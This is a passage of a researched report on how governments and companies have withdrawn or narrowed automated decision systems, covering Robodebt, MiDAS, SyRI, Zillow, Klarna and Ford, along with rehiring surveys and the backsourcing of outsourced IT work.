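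The Robodebt scheme was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it ran for almost three more years. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging during that time, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a tribunal's decision cancelled only one person's debt, so the government could lose individual cases and continue the scheme. Meanwhile, the Not My Debt campaign published recipients' accounts, which helped lawyers and journalists show that the errors were systematic.

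Victoria Legal Aid went to the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato, who had received a debt notice for about A$2,500. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million and agreed to settle a class action for A$1.2 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced how officials had set aside doubts about the scheme's legality before Cabinet adopted it as a budget measure.

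After this partial withdrawal, Centrelink could still use software to compare records, but its staff needed further proof before they could claim a debt. They could not have found that proof at the scheme's peak rate, about 52 times the rate at which Centrelink had raised debts when people checked them. The withdrawal therefore largely meant giving up debts that the government would never have claimed under the old procedure.

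### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which had cost more than $47 million to build. It compared workers' claims with employers' records and treated many discrepancies as fraud. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings, in this case over three months, so people with irregular hours often appeared to have misreported their earnings. The agency sent questions about the discrepancies to online accounts that many people no longer checked. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could owe the benefits plus a penalty of four times their value, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

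MiDAS made fraud decisions without human backup until 7 August 2015, according to the magazine Government Technology. Several people had sued in federal court that April, and the state had to respond by mid-August. Federal officials were also pressing for a change. Redden and colleagues say automatic decisions ended in September, but either date suggests that the agency acted under legal pressure long before any court ordered it to.

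An employee was now supposed to check every accusation, but a lawyer for claimants told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding cases automatically. In January 2017 a federal judge approved a settlement that halted the collection of old debts until staff had reviewed each one (Associated Press, 2017). Later that year a state law required that people make the fraud decisions. The agency kept MiDAS for its other work, so in this case too the system's authority was only narrowed.

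The state had laid off many employees when it introduced the system, and those who remained now had to redo its work. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings examined by that December were wrong. The completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

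Human involvement alone had given little protection. Government Technology reports that staff had played some part in about 28,000 of the disputed findings, and that these had a lower but still significant error rate. The employees may have had too little time, or may have trusted a system that was usually wrong. Either explanation would be a warning to an organisation that plans to narrow an AI's authority by adding an approval step.

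### The Dutch welfare systems

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. The system combined records of people's work, property, education, pensions and debts, and flagged addresses where fraud seemed more likely. Investigators then decided what to do. The government had been experimenting with such methods since about 2008 and gave SyRI its own legal basis in 2014. Cities used it on whole neighbourhoods, often poor ones. Residents usually didn't know, so nobody has a reliable count of the people affected.

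Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued over SyRI in 2018. The union also held meetings in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods where SyRI was in use, and residents asked why the government had singled them out. Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected partly to the system's secrecy, which made it hard for anyone to check how it worked.

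The Dutch government decided not to appeal the ruling against SyRI, its fraud detection system. Tamara van Ark, the minister responsible, said that SyRI had been neither efficient nor effective. She had a reason to play down its value after losing the case, but press reports also suggested that it had found only cases the authorities already knew about. Investigators could keep working without it. Some public bodies began to consider less repressive methods, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020). Nobody took over the scoring of neighbourhoods, so the withdrawal is best described as ending the task.

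A second Dutch system, better known because of the scandal around it, scored applications for childcare benefit. The tax authority used it from 2013, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials demanded whole years of benefit back over small mistakes, which ruined many of the tens of thousands of families affected. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax authority stopped using the model at about that time. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

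Here too, officials kept their jobs and the scoring ended. But the model caused only part of the harm. People chose some families for investigation without it, people sent the repayment demands, and courts upheld the harsh rule behind those demands until 2019. If the tax authority had switched off the model in 2015 and changed nothing else, many families would still have received the same demands.

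### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, mainly so that each school's results resembled its earlier ones. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' A-level grades, and good students at schools with weak past results were particularly at risk of being marked down.

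Students received their results on 13 August and protested immediately. On 17 August the government announced that they could have their teachers' grades instead, or keep the algorithm's where those were higher. The return to human judgment took four days because Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file. An insurer would have an equally good fallback if a claims handler settled every claim before the AI did, but it would then have little reason to use the AI.

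The quick cancellation caused some problems. The proportion of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, because teachers had been generous and students kept the better of two grades. The university courses some students wanted also filled up during the four days. Both problems were small compared with the harm to people accused by MiDAS.

### Cancellations in 2025 and 2026

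Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since at least 2013 to decide which benefit claims to investigate, according to National Technology News' *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*. The agency ignored repeated warnings about the system. Amnesty International notes that an official report in 2018 found that the algorithm did not treat people equally, and that the agency's former data protection officer called the operation illegal in 2020. In November 2024 an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet showed that the system disproportionately flagged people born abroad, people on low incomes and people without degrees.

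Sweden's data protection authority cited that investigation when it opened an inquiry in June 2025 into checks on parents who claim benefits for looking after a sick child (IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The benefits agency stopped using its risk scores before the inquiry ended. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the scores complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring them back because it now received data on people's absences. If software can use that data to check claims directly, the agency has mostly replaced one automated check with another.

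In 2022, Oregon similarly dropped an AI tool that helped decide which families to investigate for child neglect and adopted a screening method already common in other states, according to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022).

Some recently cancelled systems had little authority to withdraw. In 2025 Tech Monitor reported that the British government had dropped six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one intended to help job centre staff advise people looking for work. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes how the city tried to build a fair fraud detector and gave up after a pilot. Britain still uses software to flag possible benefit fraud, but its benefits department no longer routinely suspends the flagged claims, according to Big Issue.

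### Systems that came back

Australia has just restored some automated welfare penalties that it had suspended. Its Targeted Compliance Framework cuts off payments to unemployed people who miss appointments or refuse work. From April 2022 the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody changed the software to match. When an official recorded a failure, the system cancelled the payment at once. Officials had the formal authority to spare someone but in practice never used it. Information Age's *‘Not lawful’: govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers’ benefits* quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that they "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration".

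The employment department began suspending penalties in 2024 and took the system offline for several months in 2026 to rebuild it, according to Garbutt-Young's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*. The department promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) that a person would consider each case before anyone lost a payment. It resumed two kinds of penalty on 26 October 2026 and expects to restore the others in early 2027.

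Campaigners aren't convinced that the department has fixed the problem. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, points out that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. If cancellations returned to that level and each decision took an hour, about 40 full-time officials could handle them. The government can easily afford that many, but it is harder to make sure that they spend the hour thinking about the case.

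Renaming a system can make it hard to tell whether its withdrawal has lasted. Robodebt went through several names while it was running, according to Services Australia. In the Netherlands, the groups that had defeated SyRI soon campaigned against a bill they called "Super SyRI", which would let public bodies and companies pool data. Parliament passed an amended version in 2024. The law gave the authorities another way to combine personal records in search of wrongdoing, though it did not revive the old software.

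### Harm and length of use

| System | Time in use | What ended it | Who did the work afterwards | Form of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over three years, after a pilot | A Federal Court case | Staff, with proof beyond averaging | Narrowing |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | 22 months | A lawsuit and federal pressure | Staff, at least officially | Narrowing |
| SyRI | About six years under its own law | A human rights ruling | Investigators, without the risk reports | Ending the task |
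| Dutch childcare model | About seven years | A scandal and a data protection finding | Officials, without the scores | Ending the task |
| Exam algorithm | Four days after results | Student protests | Teachers, who had already graded | Return to people |
| Swedish risk scores | At least 12 years | Press and regulatory scrutiny | Software and staff, using absence data | Mostly replacement |

All six systems had done harm, or at least treated people unfairly, before they were withdrawn. This sample is biased, because harmful systems attract lawsuits and reporters. In a little-known case, the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested burglary-prediction software for four years, asked an outside institute to evaluate it, and dropped it when the results were disappointing. Still, of the 31 systems that Redden and colleagues found had been in full use, 18 ended after a government review or legal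 challenge, which suggests that agencies often needed outside pressure to withdraw them.

Systems that had been in use longer were not noticeably harder to switch off. Sweden stopped using its system after at least 12 years and Bristol after six, and neither seems to have struggled without it. Most of the systems only chose whom to investigate. People still did the investigating, so they kept their skills. A government can also investigate fewer people for a while without most of the public noticing, whereas the insurer can't process fewer claims unnoticed.

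The longer these systems were used, the more past decisions governments had to correct. Michigan had to re-examine nearly two years of accusations, and Australia had to refund about 470,000 debts raised under Robodebt. Both governments had a financial reason to delay these corrections. Michigan's penalty fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to nearly $69 million in 2014, and Australia's national budget included Robodebt's expected savings.

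A contract can make even a short experiment expensive to cancel. Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to automate applications for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Thousands of people wrongly lost benefits, and the state cancelled the ten-year contract in 2009. The two then sued each other, and the litigation lasted about three times as long as the arrangement had.

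## Companies that gave automated work back to people

A company can usually withdraw a system without waiting for a court or a new law, and it has reason to act quickly if the system is losing money. None of the five companies usually cited for automating too much and then retreating simply switched off a working system and handed its work to staff. The five are Zillow, Amazon, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford. Klarna's software took on more work after the supposed retreat, and Ford kept its AI throughout.

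### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, had published computer estimates of house prices since 2006. In 2018 it began using similar software to buy houses, which it repaired lightly and resold. At first, local estate agents worked out their own figure to compare with the software's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Zillow later cut back both checks to make offers faster and at lower cost.

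In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were too low to buy as many houses as it wanted. Zillow raised its offers in the second quarter, just after its rival Redfin had become more cautious. Michigan Public reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Its staff and contractors couldn't renovate houses quickly enough, and the median time between buying and reselling a house rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October.

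Zillow stopped making offers on houses in mid-October 2021. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose up to $265 million more the next quarter. The company had meant to keep its return on houses between a 2% gain and a 2% loss. According to its letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, the return swung by about 12 percentage points between the second quarter and the fourth, or about $42,000 on a $350,000 house.

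Employees and competitors told Bloomberg Businessweek that they blamed the way Zillow used its software more than the software itself. Pricing errors don't average out when a company buys homes, because owners accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. Local agents might have caught some of the overpayments, but they would also have had to guess prices three to six months ahead. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports that researchers at Stanford had explained the risks months before the closure.

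Zillow stopped buying houses, so it didn't need to recover any lost skill in pricing them. Selling the thousands it still owned took several quarters, but nobody had to price new purchases. Estate agents had never stopped valuing houses, and many of them paid Zillow for the names of interested buyers. The division that sold those names earned $130 million before tax in the same quarter that home buying lost $422 million. Lambert (2022) describes the company's return to that older business in *Zillow’s $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*. A company whose only product depended on the failed software could not have quit so easily.

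### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's recruiting tool, which Frimpong uses as an example of AI debris, had much less authority than Zillow's pricing software. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reports that from 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected for particular words but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in some other way. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

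Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. On either account, recruiters still chose candidates themselves. Amazon could therefore drop the tool without hiring or retraining anyone, so the case provides little evidence about whether a company can withdraw authority from AI once its work depends on it.

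Amazon's case is better evidence about how long a withdrawal lasts, because the company gave up a bad tool but kept trying to automate the task. It kept a much weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and set up another team to try again. By 2021 it had a tool that picked out promising applicants and sent them to interview without a recruiter's involvement, according to ERE (2022). An internal paper said this tool was about as precise as manual screening and showed no sign of bias against particular groups. Amazon now says it uses software in its first screening to assess how well candidates fit a job. In April 2026 it also launched a product that interviews applicants for other employers, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

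### Klarna's human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) also reports that the company's new scheme for hiring human agents had two freelancers at that point. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left.

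A week later Siemiatkowski said that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the chatbot now did the work of about 800 people. It handled two thirds of customer service chats and had begun to answer harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service. By February 2026 the figure was 850, according to Charter, and Klarna's workforce had shrunk by about half since 2022 as people left. These numbers come from Klarna, which advertises its use of AI.

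Klarna's hiring plan is consistent with them. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna used through outside firms, so they would mostly be taking work from other people. Those contractors also gave Klarna a much better fallback than the invented insurer has in its fifth year. If the chatbot had failed in 2025, a few thousand agents would have had to absorb the work of 800 more, whereas the insurer's 6 handlers would have to absorb the work of 34. Klarna's customers would have waited longer, but most of them would have got an answer.

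### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced job cuts after introducing a voice bot to answer customers' calls. Campbell (2025), in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*, puts the total at 90 jobs, including 45 in direct banking. According to the Finance Sector Union, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about the number of calls.

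The bank reversed the layoffs in August. It admitted that the 45 jobs were not redundant and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. It apologised to the staff and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving. Managers admitted to the union that they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls might last for months.

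This reversal was quick because the bank still had the staff, and they had not had time to forget how to do the work. The bank apologised for cutting the jobs but did not announce that it would switch off the bot. It therefore gave up a plan to manage with fewer people, rather than taking authority back from a system that had already replaced them.

### Whether Ford dropped its AI

Ford supplemented its AI with some 350 veteran engineers, though news outlets reported in June 2026 that it had rehired them because AI had fallen short on quality. The engineers arrived over three years and included former employees and people from Ford's suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Ford later said that it had found them "through internal promotions or new talent" (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*), so some of them had never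 left the company.

Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, admitted that the company had "mistakenly" expected AI to produce a high-quality product if given the design requirements. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems. This organisational forgetting also made the AI worse.

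Ford's specialists now run compulsory weekly design reviews, teach junior engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford also uses AI to inspect hoses and electrical connections on its assembly lines, with more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker to correct it. The compulsory reviews would have narrowed the AI's authority if it had previously decided parts of a design alone, but Ford has not described any decisions that the AI used to make without an engineer.

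Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, up from tenth the year before. But in 2025 it set the record for the most recalls by a carmaker in one year, and it still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. Recalls often involve cars designed years earlier, so better engineering would reduce them only after a delay. Ford had also put its engineering, manufacturing and quality teams under one manager in 2023, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the veterans.

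Rosenholtz suggests that Ford brought veteran engineers back temporarily to train their replacements. The AI could replace them, since part of their job is to improve it. But they are also training younger engineers, who could keep the skill in the company after the veterans retire.

### Why these companies could change course

| Company | What failed | How long the system had run | Who still knew the work | What the company did |
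|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Price forecasts, then renovation and resale | Three and a half years | Estate agents everywhere, but fewer price-setters of its own | Ended the task |
| Amazon | Biased and almost random recommendations | Under three years, as an experiment | All its recruiters | Dropped the tool and later built others |
| Klarna | Service for customers who wanted a person | Over a year | A few thousand contracted agents | Gave the AI more work and began hiring agents directly |
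| Commonwealth Bank | The estimate of how many staff it needed | Weeks | The 45 employees | Kept the jobs |
| Ford | Quality of designs | Not public | Its own veterans, former staff and suppliers' engineers | Added reviews by people and kept the AI |

Managers at the companies that made the largest changes could see losses in money or unanswered calls. Zillow could measure its pricing error on every house it resold. Commonwealth Bank was paying overtime, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. Klarna, whose complaint about quality was vaguer, made the smallest change.

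A company has less reason to reverse an automation whose errors mainly harm other people. If the insurer's AI underpaid injured customers, the company's profits would rise, much as Michigan's penalty fund did.

All five companies also had people available who could do the work, mainly because the software hadn't fully replaced them or hadn't done so for long. McDonald's came closer to simply giving the work back to people. Ivanova reports that it tried AI for drive-through orders for three years and gave up after mistakes such as an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Taking an order is quick to learn, and a fast-food chain always has people who can do it. None of these cases shows what would happen if a company tried to give people back difficult work that they hadn't done for five years.

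Somebody also had to admit the mistake. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, held a special class of shares that protected him from calls to resign, Siemiatkowski founded Klarna, and Poon could blame decisions made in "prior years". A middle manager who had promised savings from an AI system would have more to lose. Commonwealth Bank admitted its mistake only after a union went to a tribunal, so outside pressure can partly make up for a manager's reluctance. The 45 employees might have fared worse without a union that knew how busy the phones were.

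### Surveys of rehiring

Several surveys suggest that reversals are common. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports on surveys by the recruiter Robert Half and the research firm Gartner. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* covers Robert Half's Canadian results, and People Matters covers a survey by Careerminds, which helps employers manage layoffs. In October 2026, SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants, surveyed workers instead of employers.

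| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% had refilled roles they had cut because of AI |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption had restored them or similar ones |
| Careerminds | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | Of those who cut jobs because of AI, 68% had refilled at least a quarter of them |
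| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16% said AI had replaced them and they were later asked back |
| Gartner | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had reduced staff because of AI |

Reports often don't say what such percentages are shares of. TechSpot describes the 29% as a share of all companies surveyed. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same result as a share of managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI. The second reading makes more sense, because a company that never cut a role can't refill it. If a fifth of companies had cut staff, as in Gartner's survey, and 29% of those had rehired, only about 6% of all companies would have reversed a cut. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples.

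Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has a reason to publicise news that they need people after all. Careerminds sells workforce planning software as well as help with layoffs. Innovative Human Capital prints the survey's method just below a recommendation of that software. SHL's *AI at Work in 2025*, based on an earlier survey, also links to SHL's services. These commercial interests don't make the answers false, but a sponsor chooses the questions and can leave a dull result unpublished. Careerminds also surveyed only people who had made layoffs, which leaves out companies that, like Klarna, shrank by not replacing people who left.

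SHL's sample has a different problem, because it includes only people who now have jobs. Suppose AI replaces 100 workers. Their old employers rehire 30, another 20 find work elsewhere, and 50 stay unemployed or retire. A survey of employed people would include only the first two groups, so the share rehired would appear to be 60% when it was actually 30%.

SHL's 16% is also hard to believe if it is a share of all respondents. About 195 million people have jobs in the United States and Britain, so AI would have to have replaced some 31 million of them, and their employers would then have to have asked them back. TechSpot puts the layoffs blamed on AI in the past year in the hundreds of thousands. Perhaps many respondents counted losing part of their job to AI, or being moved to other duties, as being replaced.

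Forecasts add to the confusion when they appear beside survey results, because they don't measure rehiring that has already happened. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, and the research firm Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse about half of all layoffs attributed to AI.

### Personnel records and companies that kept automating

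Personnel records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Visier, which sells software for analysing such records, examined 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. According to People Matters' *Just 5% of firms profit from AI*, about 5.3% of laid-off workers typically return to their old employer, though in 2025 the rate rose to its highest since 2018. The data cover people laid off for any reason, so the rise might have little to do with AI.

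Visier's low figure and Robert Half's higher one can both be true. A company that lays off 200 people and takes back 10 has rehired 5% of them, yet its hiring manager can truthfully tell a survey that the company refilled roles it had cut. Visier's figure also excludes cut jobs that the company later fills with new people. It is more relevant to whether the insurer could get its former handlers back, but it doesn't show how many of the people who didn't return had refused an offer.

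Most companies that are changing course are still moving towards automation. S&P Global asked companies whether AI had raised or lowered their number of employees over the past year. The share reporting a fall was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting a rise, and in the companies' forecasts for 2026 the gap was 2 points. These figures count companies rather than jobs, so a large cut weighs no more than a small one. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 41% of American employees told Gallup in February 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI, up three points from the previous quarter.

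Commonwealth Bank restored far fewer jobs than Australian banks have since cut or planned to cut. It cut 176 technology and engineering jobs in 2026 and was extending an AI agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. National Australia Bank plans to cut up to 2,500 jobs by mid-2027, about 55 times the number Commonwealth Bank restored, and put savings into technology, according to International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026). AI accounts for only some of these cuts. In November a parliamentary inquiry called in the heads of the four largest banks over thousands of job losses to AI and to cheaper workers abroad, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

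Reliably measuring how often companies take tasks back from AI would require a list of the tasks they had delegated and a record of what later happened to each. Job numbers are a poor substitute because a company can rehire people without reducing its AI's authority, as Ford did with its cameras, or end an AI project without rehiring anyone.

### The terms on which people come back

Commonwealth Bank's employees could keep their old jobs because the bank reversed its decision to replace them before they had left. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* quotes a union leader who said that the weeks of worry had already done damage. Once people have left, the job on offer is often different. Klarna recruits freelance agents, including enthusiastic customers, who choose their own hours and can work from anywhere in Sweden. Their pay starts at 400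 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. Ford's veterans returned as reviewers and teachers. Forrester expected most companies to refill jobs with cheaper workers abroad, which would give the work back to people but not help those who had lost their jobs.

Former staff with rare knowledge can ask for more money. In SHL's survey, many people whose employers had asked them back wanted higher pay. According to Forkast, Robert Half found that rehired workers often earn 20% to 35% more than the old job paid, but those jobs had been redesigned and also required data skills. Paying that premium to 34 handlers on £50,000 each would add £340,000 to £595,000 a year to the £1.7 million the insurer already expected to spend.

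In the Careerminds survey, nearly a third of HR leaders said bringing roles back had cost more than cutting them saved, according to The HR Digest. Nicole Gorton, a director at Robert Half, told Information Age that companies might do better to keep and retrain their staff than to cut jobs and recruit again later. Her advice is more credible because recruiters like Robert Half would earn less if companies followed it.

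## Bringing outsourced work back in-house

Many organisations have contracted out difficult work, cut the staff who used to do it, and wanted it back years later. Management researchers call bringing the work back in-house "backsourcing". It is a precedent for taking work back from AI because a contractor, like an AI system, works out of the customer's sight while the customer's ability to do the work fades.

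### How often work comes back

American local governments regularly take services back from contractors. Every five years the International City/County Management Association asks them how they deliver services such as rubbish collection. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner compared each government's answers from one survey to the next. Between 1992 and 1997, governments newly contracted out about 18% of services and brought about 11% back in-house. Between 1997 and 2002, they newly contracted out about 12% and brought back about 18%. Warner and Hefetz found in *Insourcing and outsourcing* that the two shares were roughly equal between 2002 and 2007.

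Some of these recorded returns may never have happened, because a different official may have filled in the later survey and read the questions differently. Many governments also split a service between contractors and their own staff. A city whose crews still collect rubbish in half its districts can take back the other half fairly easily, because it has kept its depots, lorries and supervisors.

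Bringing work back in-house is also common in information technology (IT). Dwayne Whitten and Dorothy Leidner published a survey of 160 managers in 2006. *Backsourcing of Software Development*, a review of IT research by Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen (2021), reports that 70 of them had kept their outsourcing arrangement, 54 had brought the work back and 36 had changed contractor. So 60% of the managers who ended an arrangement brought the work back. They were more likely to do this than to change contractor if the quality of the work had been poor. The survey can't show how often outsourcing ends, since managers who had ended a contract may have been more willing to answer.

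Veltri, Saunders and Kavan, in *Information Systems Backsourcing* (2008), distinguish between customers that bring work back in-house because of problems, such as rising costs or poor service, and those that do so to take advantage of an opportunity, such as a merger or a new executive. The reason affects how hard the return will be. A customer that leaves over a quarrel needs help from a contractor it has fallen out with, whereas one that leaves because of a merger can often stay on good terms with the contractor.

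Molléri and colleagues found 26 cases of outsourced work being brought back in-house in 17 papers, usually because of problems with the outsourcing. Poor quality came up 12 times and high costs 11 times. Lack of control, a bad relationship with the contractor and the contractor's lack of competence each came up eight times, and changes of strategy or management six times. A manager at a small chemical company complained about contractors' staff, saying that customers "pay for them to learn your business" and the contractor then moves them to other clients. Organisations' reasons for not bringing work back were a lack of people able to do it, the cost of switching and dependence on the contractor.

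### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

In December 2002 the American bank JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its technology, including data centres, help desks and networks. About 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM. They had to interview for their own jobs, according to CIO's *Backsourcing Pain*, and IBM told some that their jobs would probably be gone within a year or two. Some left as soon as they could.

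The bank merged with a rival, Bank One, on 1 July 2004. Bank One had cancelled an outsourcing deal a few years earlier, and its technology chief, Austin Adams, took the same post at the merged bank. *JPMorgan Reclaims IT* (Gibson, 2004) reports that Adams had taken work back from outside firms six times at earlier companies. Baseline magazine reported that Bank One had also invested more than $500 million in three data centres. An analyst quoted in Bank Systems & Technology's *JPMorgan Chase Cancels Outsourcing Deal With IBM* said it made no economic sense to pay for both those centres and IBM's.

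On 15 September, 21 months after the contract was signed, JPMorgan Chase (2004) and IBM jointly announced that the work would return to the bank. The bank said the merger had given it the scale and skills to run its own technology. Channel Insider's *Why JP Morgan Chase Really Dropped IBM* (2005) also attributes the decision to cost-cutting after the merger, not to poor work by IBM. The 4,000 people began moving back in January 2005, less than four months after the announcement.

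Nearly all of them returned, according to Baseline. The bank said its computing was as efficient as before and that it no longer paid IBM a margin of 15% to 20% on hardware and software. It had also finished moving 94 million credit card accounts to a single system, a project IBM had begun. But Adams couldn't yet say how much bringing the work back in-house had saved overall, and expected the savings to become clearer in two or three years.

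Current and former employees gave CIO a less favorable account. Projects slowed down, some routine work went undone, and managers spent years preparing first to outsource and then to take everything back. David Rosario, a network engineer, returned to find Bank One employees doing the same job as him. His post was soon among 12 that the bank planned to cut in his department, though he had already found another job there. A bank spokesperson denied any struggle, saying the staff had "simply changed employers, not jobs".

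Nobody has published the cost of leaving the contract. The analyst in Bank Systems & Technology suspected a termination fee, because IBM did not expect the cancellation to affect its results that year. She also suspected that the deal was not yet profitable for IBM. Datamation's *IBM Loses JPMorgan Outsourcing Deal* reports that IBM expected the cancellation to help its earnings in 2005, which fits her second guess. If IBM was losing money on the deal, it had little reason to obstruct JPMorgan's exit.

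The spokesperson's remark also shows that this return is weak evidence about lost skill, because the same people had looked after the same systems throughout. The invented insurer would be in a similar position if its 34 former handlers had spent the two years settling its claims at another firm.

### Returns that failed or cost too much

Molléri and colleagues found one attempt that failed completely. A government body wanted to take back the development and running of its software. It appointed a planning team, ran a pilot, recorded the problems at each stage and wrote a plan for transferring knowledge. But its operations still depended on the contractor, and the tasks were so interconnected that it was hard to take over one without the others, so it went back to the original contract.

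A company with about 150,000 employees brought its IT back in-house, but with much more disruption than JPMorgan Chase had. Its contract had no exit terms, so it spent two months negotiating them while its relationship with the contractor broke down. It then ended the contract early, before it had enough capable staff, which interrupted services. The contractor kept some of the key people the company wanted. The company got existing systems running but had to suspend new software development while it rebuilt its staff.

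A telecoms company taught its contractor how to make its products. By the time the company wanted part of the work back, only the contractor still had the expertise, and the contractor had become a competitor. One person involved said the company had to pay "a huge amount" to get that part back.

The true failure rate is probably higher than one complete failure in 26 cases. *Bringing it home* (Lassenius, Mohagheghi and Seide Molléri, 2025) points out that organisations may not report failed attempts, and that accounts of them may not use the word "backsourcing", so a search would miss them. Earlier studies also judged success by asking managers and others who had taken part.

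### What made returns work

Lassenius and colleagues studied a much larger return at NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, which manages a third of the national budget. They interviewed 61 people, including contractors, although one of the three researchers worked for NAV. In 2016 outside firms developed and maintained 91% of the software components NAV analysed, and NAV's own staff weren't allowed to change the code. From 2017 NAV took back more than 100 systems. It finished most of the work by the end of 2019 and the last group in early 2021. Between 2017 and 2021 it went from 90 developers to 309.

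NAV's contracts required a departing firm to help its successor for up to a year, for a fee. NAV used these terms to take over the systems itself. It ended no contract early, and in three areas it used optional extra years to finish recruiting and training. It also waived the financial penalties for serious faults, because the contractors were liable for the code and would not otherwise have let NAV's inexperienced staff work on it. The contracts gave NAV time and help that the company with 150,000 employees had to negotiate for during a dispute.

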